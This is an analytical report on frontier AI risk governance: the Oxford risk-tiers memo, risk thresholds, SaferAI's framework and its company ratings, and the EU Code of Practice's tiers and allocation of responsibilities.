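*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos, Schuett and colleagues, June 2025) reports the results of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, held with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. It proposes that companies sort AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards fixed in advance for each tier. Its example has four tiers: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. The paper says the number of tiers and the cut-offs between them should depend on how much risk society will tolerate.

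A chart of severity against likelihood shows which risk band a harm falls in. Caputo and colleagues give four illustrative ratings, and say that charts used in practice should define each category in numbers. The table below lists the four ratings with the expected harm for each, counting a minor harm as 1 unit and using two hypothetical values for a serious harm.

| Harm | Chance | Verdict | Expected harm if serious = 50 | Expected harm if serious = 1,000 |
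| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 85% | Acceptable | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Serious | 1% | Acceptable | 0.5 | 10 |
| Minor | 95% | Unacceptable | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Serious | 5% | Unacceptable | 2.5 | 50 |

If a minor harm counts as 1 unit and a serious harm as 50, a single cut-off at 0.9 units of expected harm reproduces all four verdicts. A single cut-off is possible for any ratio between 17 and 95. But at a ratio of 1,000, the acceptable 1% chance of serious harm carries more than ten times the expected harm of the unacceptable 95% chance of minor harm. Catastrophes are far more than 95 times as bad as everyday harms, so a company that copied these percentages would not be sorting its models by expected harm. To avoid the misranking that Cox found in risk matrices, it would need a much lower limit on the probability of the worst outcomes.

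The two middle bands in the example are also narrow. "Risky" and "dangerous" must both fit between 85% and 95% for minor harm, and between 1% and 5% for serious harm. Few estimates of AI risk are precise enough to place a risk in one band rather than the other.

Caputo and colleagues expect risk estimates to be imprecise and propose safety buffers. In their example, a company that estimates a 3% chance of serious harm but could be wrong by a factor of two would treat the chance as 6%, which is unacceptable. The buffer should be wider where measurement is worse, and wider still in higher tiers.

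They also set an order of preference for defining the tiers:

1. Use quantitative estimates of likelihood and severity where the evidence allows. Cybersecurity is the best candidate, because companies and agencies already report attacks, and small AI-enabled attacks will probably come before large ones.
2. Where numbers are impossible, write a set of representative scenarios. The top tier corresponds to a scenario that comes true in full, and lower tiers to partial versions of it.
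3. Where scenarios do not work either, define tiers by what the model can do.

The quantitative method does not work for many of the AI risks that worry people. The outcomes of losing control of a model vary too widely for a good estimate of severity, and Caputo and colleagues consider damage to fundamental rights inherently hard to quantify. A company that follows their approach will therefore have numerical tiers for cyberattacks and verbal tiers for other risks, and will struggle to compare them.

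### When to classify a model

| Stage | Evidence | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before pretraining, the first and largest phase of training | A forecast from the planned computing power, data and design | A preliminary tier, and protection against theft of the model from the start |
| During pretraining | Tests of unfinished versions | Extra precautions if the model is ahead of the forecast |
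| After pretraining | Tests of the base model, with information about likely attackers and planned improvements | A fuller estimate of the risk |
| After post-training, which shapes how the model behaves | New tests with safeguards in place, such as refusals of dangerous requests | More safeguards, or a decision about release |
| After release | New attackers, new ways around the safeguards, or tools that make the model more capable | A new classification, and more safeguards if the tier rises |

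A risk budget is one of two ways Caputo and colleagues describe to attach safeguards to a tier. It lets the company choose any safeguards that bring the risk down to an acceptable tier. In their hypothetical example, a new refusal technique makes it 10% harder to get dangerous help from a model and costs $500,000. If a model had a 5.4% chance of causing serious harm and that chance fell in proportion, the technique would reduce it to about 4.9%, just below the unacceptable band. Without a safety buffer, a company could move a model out of that band by paying for a very small improvement.

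A regulator could instead require certain safeguards in each tier, whatever they cost. This is less flexible, but makes sense where nobody can measure how well a safeguard works, or where the regulator does not trust companies to balance cost against safety. Protection against model theft is one safeguard it might require. If attackers can remove the safeguards, neither method helps, and a very capable model may stay in the unacceptable tier.

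### No tier has a signatory

Caputo and colleagues do not name a decision maker for any tier in the memo. They write that companies have the expertise to manage these risks but also commercial reasons to cut corners, especially on their most advanced systems. They call for independent institutions and for auditors who can examine a company's internal practices, and they warn that companies may capture both auditors and regulators. They report a consensus at the meeting that the current mix of roles for companies, governments and third parties is probably not the best one.

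The memo has four scoring tiers but no escalation tiers, and it does not specify who places a model in a tier or who may approve a "dangerous" one. It refers throughout to "risk managers" without specifying their rank. It states that a company should not deploy a system whose risk it cannot reduce to an acceptable level, but a product manager could declare the level acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues come closer to the military rule. A company that crosses a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, which might have a veto or have to give permission. With two thresholds, this could apply to risks between them, while the company could not proceed with a risk above the higher one. But notification is one of several options they offer, along with further tests and outside evaluators, and they do not say which levels of risk should go to the board and which to the regulator.

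### Who should choose the acceptable level

Koessler and colleagues think companies should set their own limits for now, but that regulators should ultimately set them because the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company. Caputo and colleagues likewise want public deliberation and governments to decide how much risk is acceptable.

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies in these industries commonly define acceptable risk, while companies have to prove that they meet the standard. AI companies, by contrast, mostly govern themselves. Behrens and Özcan's organization, the International Center for Future Generations, has urged governments to agree on international thresholds.

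Governments disagree about how much risk is acceptable, even for familiar technologies. According to Behrens and Özcan, the US limit on the chance of reactor failure is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while the French limit is ten times stricter. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and the industry.

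For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements in late 2024, and 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, and that neither companies nor governments should do so alone, but they did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold. Most of the invitations went to a network that advises the OECD, an intergovernmental organization that co-ran the survey. The researchers also warn that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

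Regulators can give affected people a say by inferring what they tolerate from the risks they take in daily life, such as driving, by surveying them, or by holding a public consultation, as the US nuclear regulator did when it set its safety goals in 1983. Daily life is a poor guide here because people choose to drive, while the victim of an AI-enabled attack may never have used the model. A consultation at least asks the people concerned, but it works only if they can see what they are being asked to accept. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants in a discussion at the 2025 AI Action Summit warned that precise probabilities can hide the value judgments behind them.

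A government that sets the risk threshold still needs someone to estimate whether a model meets it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom wanted companies to produce the basic estimates and outside evaluators to challenge them with independent information. This division of labor is sensible because companies know their models best but also have the most to gain from a low estimate. Participants added that an organization that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer.

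### Whether benefits should count

Caputo and colleagues accept that benefits might one day justify releasing even a high-risk system, because a model that a company withholds cannot help people find cures for diseases. For now, they recommend that companies focus on harm, since the benefits of AI are diffuse, hard to predict and hard to compare with deaths.

Shipping regulators have tried to weigh benefits against deaths, using aviation to work out how much benefit should offset one death and company revenue to measure benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, since revenue may not reflect a fundamental scientific advance. Medicines look like a better precedent, though the patient who runs the risk also gets the treatment, whereas an AI company's customers may benefit while other people bear the risk. Danish regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects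 and revise the judgment as patient data come in.

Koessler and colleagues want regulators to count benefits when they define a risk threshold, so that a more useful technology gets a looser threshold. Once the threshold is set, a company should not be able to argue shortly before a launch that its model is too valuable to delay.

### What still prevents numerical tiers

Most existing limits quantify severity but not likelihood. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but sets no maximum probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 10% on expressing its risk tolerance in probabilities. That company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but specifies no likelihood.

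*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., February 2026) lists obstacles to setting risk thresholds. Many companies measure marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to a baseline, but some use their own previous model as the baseline and others use a competitor's. If each new model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe compared with its latest rival, ten releases add a full percentage point, even though no company has exceeded a limit of 0.1 percentage points.

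Ziosi and colleagues also found no settled way to add up different risks. A company may judge the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation acceptable individually without ever asking whether their combined risk is acceptable. Many companies leave out safety margins, though the EU's Code of Practice requires them. A numerical score can give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use it to compare different kinds of danger.

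Jackson and colleagues also object that most risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, even though an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has four steps and a novice using AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The novice completes all four about 6% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if one underlying skill decides them all. Analysts can model the links between steps, but with ten uncertain quantities they have 45 pairs to consider.

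No one can check estimates of expected harm from catastrophes against events, because the catastrophes have not happened. Many estimates may also be too low, since they cover only the scenarios that analysts thought of. A low estimate can still help a company choose between safeguards, because two risk models that disagree about the expected damage may agree on which safeguard reduces it most. But to declare a system acceptable, a company needs to know how bad the risk could be, and it cannot learn that from an estimate that leaves out unknown scenarios.

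These obstacles are not permanent. Experiments that measure how much an AI model helps novices can test single steps of a risk model, even if nobody can test the whole. At the 2025 summit, some participants pointed out that nuclear power was new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose combining guarantees against a few categorically unacceptable events with probabilities for everything else. A company would then not have to calculate an acceptable chance of the very worst outcomes, but it would have to prove that they cannot happen.

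### Which elements survive

| Element of the military model | Koessler and colleagues (2024) | Caputo and colleagues (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity scale | Kept in principle, in units such as deaths or dollars, with no fixed ranks | Kept in outline, with "minor" and "serious" harm left undefined |
| Probability scale | Kept, preferably as numbers | Kept for risks that companies can quantify |
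| Fixed matrix | Replaced by limits that someone sets in advance | Partly: a sample chart without final cut-offs |
| Named authority that rises with risk | Partly: a board or regulator may receive notice or hold a veto | Dropped |
| Acceptance before people are exposed | Partly: a check against the limit before training or release, with permission as an option | Partly: classification at every stage, but no signature |
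| Record of initial and residual risk | Partly: new estimates after new safeguards, but no required record | Partly: classification before and after safeguards, with reports or outside audits |
| Concurrence by the users' representative | Dropped, though public consultation may shape the limit | Dropped, though public deliberation should set the acceptable level |

Both proposals would give the public a say in the general limit but not in any particular release. A soldiers' representative can refuse a single vehicle trial because of a faulty battery, while a citizen who helped set a limit would have to trust someone else's estimate that a model stays below it. But both proposals also include a level of risk above which a company should not go ahead, a protection that soldiers lack.

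## SaferAI's risk management framework and company ratings

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to show how a company can translate a tolerable level of harm into test scores and safeguards that it can measure. Without those steps, an engineer cannot use a limit on expected harm to decide how to respond to a test result. Most of the paper's authors worked at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. SaferAI also turned the framework into a list of criteria and graded the companies against it.

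The framework covers finding risks, analyzing them, reducing them with safeguards, and governing the people who do this work. Campos and colleagues observed that AI companies had mostly written their safety policies without building on the risk management literature. The framework borrows from aviation, nuclear power and finance rather than the military, and contains no risk matrix.

### One risk, from scenario to paired thresholds

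Their worked example concerns cyberattacks, with fictional figures. A company would proceed as follows:

1. Model the risk. Write out the steps by which the model could lead to harm, such as a criminal group using it to find security flaws, and estimate the probability and severity of each.
2. State a risk tolerance. In the example, the yearly chance of more than $500 million in economic damage must stay below 1%.
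3. Choose a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger, and set a threshold for it. Here the threshold is a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.
4. Choose a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. Here it is security level 3 on a scale of how hard a model is to steal.
5. Pair the two. Once the model scores 60%, the company must have reached security level 3. If it cannot, it has to stop development until it can.

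The company needs evidence that connects Cybench scores to harm. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts might decide which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Tasks chosen this way would form a benchmark whose scores relate to real-world risk. The company should also watch for danger signs that its own tests cannot show, such as growing criminal use of language models.

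Once a company fixes any two of the tolerance, the danger threshold and the safeguard threshold, the third follows. Suppose that analysts can estimate the yearly chance of a $500 million attack if criminals had free use of a model. (The figures in this table are invented.)

| Cybench score | Yearly chance without safeguards | Share of the risk that safeguards must remove to reach 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
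| 60% | 5% | 80% |
| 70% | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 20% | 95% |

If the best available safeguards remove 90% of the risk, the company cannot go beyond a score of 70%. Campos and colleagues think companies are often in this position. Few safeguards work against the gravest risks, so the main thing a company can adjust is its model's capabilities.

The sample pair of thresholds is incomplete. Security level 3 makes a model harder to steal, but a criminal with an ordinary paid account has no need to steal it. The framework covers this gap by asking for control indicators of three kinds:

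- containment, such as a security level that outsiders have audited
- deployment, such as how often users get past the model's safeguards in a month
- assurance, meaning positive evidence that a model able to cause serious harm will not do so, such as the share of its internal components that researchers can explain

As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance method that gives strong guarantees for large language models.

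Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a budget. A company that wants a better coding model can allocate more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other risks. A single budget avoids the problem of separate limits for each risk, but it does not cap the total across companies. Some of the sample tolerances are also generous. One allows a 10% chance each year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, which compounds to about 65% over a decade. Like Koessler and colleagues, Campos and colleagues would have companies set the tolerance only until regulators do.

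Most of this work can happen before the final training run. Companies can use trends from earlier models to predict which thresholds a new one will cross, and they need to start early because security upgrades are slow. Starting early also means they don't have to decide on safeguards in the weeks before a launch, when commercial pressure is strongest. During training, the company measures its indicators repeatedly and has testers look for dangers missing from the risk model. For example, once models could read long documents, a user could supply dangerous knowledge that the model had never learned.

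Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously show that a pair of thresholds keeps risk below the tolerance. A pair is still useful because it commits the company to a particular safeguard at a particular score, and an outsider with access can check both.

### The governance roles

| Category | Who or what it includes |
| --- | --- |
| Decision-making | A senior manager who owns each risk, a senior committee for risk decisions, go/no-go rules, and an escalation process for changes in risk level |
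| Advice and challenge | A chief risk officer who makes no risk decisions, and a central risk team that challenges management and prepares information for the board |
| Culture | Leaders who stress safety, and staff who can report problems without retaliation |
| Oversight | A board committee for audit or risk, or a separate body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Audit | Internal auditors who report to the board's audit committee, and outside specialists |
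| Transparency | Public disclosure of risks and governance, and incident reports to regulators or industry bodies |

Most of these roles also appear in Schuett's three lines of defense. The framework is closer to the military approach in two places. One is the risk register, a central record that could list each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, its paired thresholds and the planned next steps. The register resembles the military's hazard tracking system, except that its levels describe only the company's riskiest AI model.

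The other is the escalation process. In Schuett's scheme, a manager decides whether to pass bad news upward, while in SaferAI's framework a change in the level of risk should trigger escalation. But Campos and colleagues describe the process in a single sentence and do not specify who should be told about each level of risk.

### From framework to rating

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. Chow (2024) reported in TIME that xAI came last, and that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, wanted a clear standard for how companies handle risk. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's account of the method, reports that every company fell far short of a strong grade, which required a score above 4 out of 5. SaferAI released a new edition in July 2025 with 65 criteria, each scored from 0% to 100%, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*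 (2025).

The latest version of the ratings, which SaferAI revised in 2026, covers the 12 companies that kept a promise made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a safety framework. SaferAI now grades only these frameworks, whereas the first edition also counted research papers and reports on individual models. SaferAI explains that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a research paper may describe a single experiment. It adds that counting other publications would favor companies that publish a great deal, and that reports on individual models vary too much in detail to compare.

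The four dimensions count equally, at 25% each, but the weights inside them differ.

| Dimension | Weights within the dimension |
| --- | --- |
| Risk identification | Known risks 40%, unknown risks 20%, risk modeling 40% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk tolerance 35%, indicators and paired thresholds 65% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards 50%, monitoring 50% |
| Risk governance | Decision-making 25%, advice and challenge 20%, audit 20%, oversight 20%, culture 10%, transparency 5% |

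For each criterion, graders choose 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the practice, 50% means it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100% means it could hardly be better. A company that writes "we may consider" gets a lower score than one that writes "we will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked that they had treated all the companies alike.

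| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
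| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practices combined | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The last row combines the highest scores that any company earned on each criterion. SaferAI's summary gives the overall figure as 54%. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score nearly three times the median.

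Combining the companies' best practices raises the governance score to 75%, because companies can borrow risk committees and auditors from banking and other industries, and a few have. It raises the risk analysis score to only 28%, because no company analyzes risk well. No company scored above 10% for attaching probabilities to its risk tolerance, or for setting a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to get past them may succeed. Companies have therefore barely put numbers on the paired thresholds at the center of the framework. SaferAI suggests that companies may be able to improve governance just by adopting known methods, but may need methods that don't exist yet to improve risk analysis.

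### Boards, challenge and audit

These are the detailed scores for five of the governance criteria.

| Company | Board risk committee | Central risk function | Challenge to management | Reporting to management and board | Internal audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| G42 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
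| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 90% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI and Naver both scored 90% for a board risk committee. At Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision, while at OpenAI, a board committee can review management's decisions and the board can reverse them. The criterion measures oversight of risk decisions, so it does not distinguish a board that must approve a risk from one that may intervene afterward. Anthropic's framework has no such committee, although its board receives the main safety reports. Anthropic scored 75% on a separate criterion for oversight bodies outside the board because of its Long-Term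 Benefit Trust.

A central risk function is a team that coordinates all of a company's risk management. Nine companies scored zero on this criterion. NVIDIA scored highest, at 50%, because it has teams with the authority to intervene, though its framework does not specify their roles.

No company scored above 50% for having people who can challenge management. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders may decide without the group.

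Amazon has a reporting rule much like an escalation tier. When a model exceeds a critical capability threshold, the testing team must report the result to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel, so nobody has to judge whether the result is serious enough to report. SaferAI gave Amazon 50% for this rule, on a criterion that makes up less than 1% of the overall score.

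Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest because its framework falls under the company's independent audit procedures, but SaferAI could not tell whether the auditors would examine the risks of AI models or only check whether staff had followed procedure.

The Future of Life Institute, a US think tank that grades AI companies on safety, printed governance scores on the same criteria for five companies in July 2025. For a board risk committee, OpenAI had 90%, Anthropic 25%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI zero. All five had zero for a central risk function. (The 17% printed at the start of that row is the criterion's weight.)

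### The 2026 editions

In the 2026 version of its ratings, SaferAI still grades Anthropic on a policy from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. The highest overall score in the table is therefore for a policy that is no longer in force.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* also ranks Anthropic first overall and in five of six domains. OpenAI leads on risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI received a failing grade, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. No company earned more than a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

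SaferAI rates only what a company's framework commits it to do, while the institute also considers matters such as technical research and uses information from the companies as well as public data. The two can therefore rank companies differently. SaferAI places Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the institute has rated Google DeepMind higher, and another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI attributes the difference to Meta's firmer commitments on risk modeling and on monitoring models after release. SaferAI's rating is a better guide to what Meta has promised than to how much safety work it does.

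### Promises and conduct

A company can raise or lower its SaferAI score by rewriting a document. In July 2025, Google DeepMind scored 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk, when its framework named three internal councils. A later version replaced the names with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and the score fell to 10%, though the councils may still be meeting.

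The opposite error, giving a company credit for a promise it does not keep, is more dangerous. xAI had committed to sharing the results of its model tests but released Grok 4 without the usual report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) describes a "persistent gap" between companies' published frameworks and their actual safety practices.

SaferAI accepts that its scores may underrate companies that do more than they publish and overrate those that do less, but says its criteria cover practices that companies ought to document publicly. If a company keeps good practices secret, outsiders can't hold the company to those practices. SaferAI also says that only independent audits could show which companies do what they say.

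The reply is persuasive if the rating is meant to measure accountability, particularly now that California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, including for failing to follow its own framework. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A rating that deducts points for vague language counters that incentive, which may be its most useful effect.

A score also shows only that a framework describes a practice, not that the practice is good. A company could earn full marks for a precise capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. SaferAI says judging quality would require internal documents and evidence that the safeguards work.

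### Weights and graders

SaferAI set the weights by its own judgment of what matters, and some of the rankings depend on them. OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on risk identification and analysis but lower on treatment and governance. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would come first.

The scores are also uncertain. G42's score for internal audit appears as 10%, 25% and 50% in different parts of SaferAI's 2026 version, and Microsoft's appears as both 50% and 75%. Some governance scores in the main results differ from those in the detailed scoring table by up to four points. Between July 2025 and the later version, OpenAI's score for challenge to management fell from 75% to 50%, and its score for go/no-go rules rose from 50% to 75%. SaferAI lists only xAI and Google DeepMind as having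 revised their frameworks during the assessment, so OpenAI's scores probably changed because the graders judged the same text differently.

Most of these differences have little effect on the totals. Internal audit makes up 2.5% of the overall score, so even the difference between 10% and 50% changes G42's total by only one point. SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable graders could disagree, and has published its reasoning for every score so that readers can challenge it. A one-point lead is therefore not meaningful, though the wide gaps in the table, such as the one between OpenAI and Cohere, would remain under almost any regrading.

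### Grading by one's own framework

SaferAI based its criteria on a framework by Campos and colleagues, most of whom worked at SaferAI. A company that managed risk well by another method, such as a matrix with required signatures, would lose points for lacking paired indicators.

SaferAI responds that the criteria adapt long-standing practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and resemble parts of the EU's Code of Practice. It set the criteria above current practice to show how far companies are from what those industries would expect. The combined score of 51% gives this response some support, since about half of what SaferAI asks for is already in at least one company's framework.

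The answer works better for governance than for risk analysis. Internal auditors and board committees are standard in many industries, so it is fair to criticize AI companies for lacking them. But Campos and colleagues themselves think current methods cannot produce a fully numerical risk tolerance for AI, with thresholds proven to keep risk below it, so a low score on risk analysis partly reflects the state of the science.

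SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates that ranks third. SaferAI discloses this. A framework written with the grader's help would naturally meet more of the grader's criteria, so SaferAI's involvement does not show that the score is wrong. SaferAI suggests that companies outside the leading five developers may also score well on some criteria because they face less pressure to carry out their promises, which makes ambitious promises easier to make.

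### What earns points

| Element of the military model | In SaferAI's rating |
| --- | --- |
| Severity scale | Partly: points for stating how much harm is too much and for rating the severity of scenarios, with no fixed ranks required |
| Probability scale | Partly: points for probabilities in the risk tolerance and for rating how likely scenarios are |
| Fixed matrix | Not measured; paired thresholds take its place |
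| Named authority that rises with risk | Partly: points for risk owners and go/no-go rules, but none for sending higher risks to more senior people |
| Acceptance before people are exposed | Partly: points for rules on release and for a promise to stop if safeguards fall short, but no signature required |
| Record of initial and residual risk | Partly: points for a system that tracks risks |
| Concurrence by the users' representative | Not measured; the nearest criteria reward public consultation on the risk tolerance and oversight bodies outside the board |

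SaferAI's rating omits part of the framework's escalation process. Campos and colleagues wanted decisions to escalate when the level of risk changes, but the rating criterion gives points for escalation "in case of incidents". NVIDIA scored 75% on this criterion, partly for regular safety drills, which prepare staff for an emergency but do not determine who must approve a dangerous model before its release.

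A company that adopted the military's acceptance rule in full would add less than five points out of 100 to its rating, even with perfect marks on the three relevant criteria. Those criteria cover risk owners, go/no-go rules and escalation, and each is worth about 1.6% of the total.

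## Risk tiers and assigned responsibilities in the EU Code of Practice

Unlike SaferAI, which can only give a company a lower rating, the European Union can force it to change. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning those that arise from such models' abilities and could cause harm at scale, for example to public health or security. The law leaves the details to a code of practice, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had co-written the 2024 paper on risk thresholds.

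The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. It puts risk scoring and assigned responsibility in one official text. The chapter follows civilian risk management and does not cite the military standard.

### From a list of risks to a release decision

A company that signs the chapter has to take these steps before it puts a model on the EU market:

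1. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, such as risks to democratic processes.
2. Define tiers for each risk. The tiers must be measurable, rest on what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company outlines the safeguards each tier would require and forecasts when its models will enter the next one. Outside the four compulsory risks, it may use other criteria if tiers do not fit.
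3. Estimate the probability and severity of harm, using tests of the model and an analysis of how harm could come about.
4. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin for errors in testing, later gains in ability and safeguards that fail.
5. Proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and go through the assessment again.

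In an invented example, a company sets three tiers for cyberattacks according to how often a model can break into a simulated corporate network without help: 10%, 40% and 80% of attempts. A new model succeeds in 35%. The testers think better tools could add ten percentage points after release, so the company places the model in the 40% tier. Its plan for that tier is to check the identity of customers who do security work. If those checks are not ready and nothing else makes the risk acceptable, the company has to delay the release.

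A risk matrix is one of the formats the Code allows for the estimate in step 3. One of its examples pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and another pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. The tiers in step 2 do not have to use these estimates. The company must consider the estimates when it decides, but no formula connects them to the tiers, so a test score could determine the decision almost alone. The Oxford memo, which Caputo and colleagues wrote while the Code was in draft, ranked tiers based on ability as the last resort.

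The Code requires companies to judge their overall risk but gives no method for combining different risks, so each company has to devise its own. Ziosi and colleagues still considered combining risks an open problem in 2026.

By the time of release, the company must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on models. The report must justify the company's judgment that the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how the company made its decision. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version with the justification without delay. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

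### Four responsibilities and three lines

Samwald and colleagues divide the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. A company that follows the arrangement in this table is normally considered compliant, and a company that prefers a different one has to justify it.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Closest part of the three lines of defense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight of how the company manages risk | A board committee, or an independent body such as a council | The board, which stands above the lines |
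| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | First line |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Second line |
| Assurance that the process is adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside ones | Third line |

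The Code divides responsibilities much as Schuett's three lines do, except that his scheme allows the product team to score its own risks. Under the Code, the executive for support and monitoring is responsible for risk assessments and may not also run the business that creates the risk. The military scheme lacks this separation.

The same rule in the Code would prevent a safety team that answers to the head of research from filling the second-line role by itself, though the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for developers, suggests that technical safety and security teams can belong to the second line.

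The requirements are lighter for smaller companies, which can make a single director responsible for oversight and have their board, rather than an internal audit team, periodically assess the process.

Companies evidently needed help interpreting these provisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) offers a legal analysis and a checklist. It focuses on the four responsibilities because "the need for clarification is greatest here".

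### A higher tier does not require a higher signature

The Code does not require decisions to move to a more senior body as risk rises. A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, but the Code does not specify who in the company decides this. The board committee oversees the process but need not approve any particular model. Executives may delegate responsibilities to managers, and the Code does not require managers to refer any decision to someone more senior. The Code calls finished frameworks and reports "confirmed", which means only that they have received the approvals required by the company's own procedures.

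The company with the hacking tests could therefore let its head of product approve models in both the 10% and 80% tiers. It would have to describe this to the AI Office, which could object that responsibilities should be appropriate to the risk. But the AI Office would have to notice the problem and win the argument, while the military's fixed rule makes both steps unnecessary.

The Code's rules on incidents set fixed reporting deadlines according to severity. A company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and serious harm to someone's health within fifteen. These deadlines work much like escalation tiers, except that they apply after the harm has occurred and the reports go to a regulator instead of the company's own leaders.

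GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that outsiders also have limited visibility into how providers monitor and escalate worrying findings about biological risk before an incident, whether or not the model has been released.

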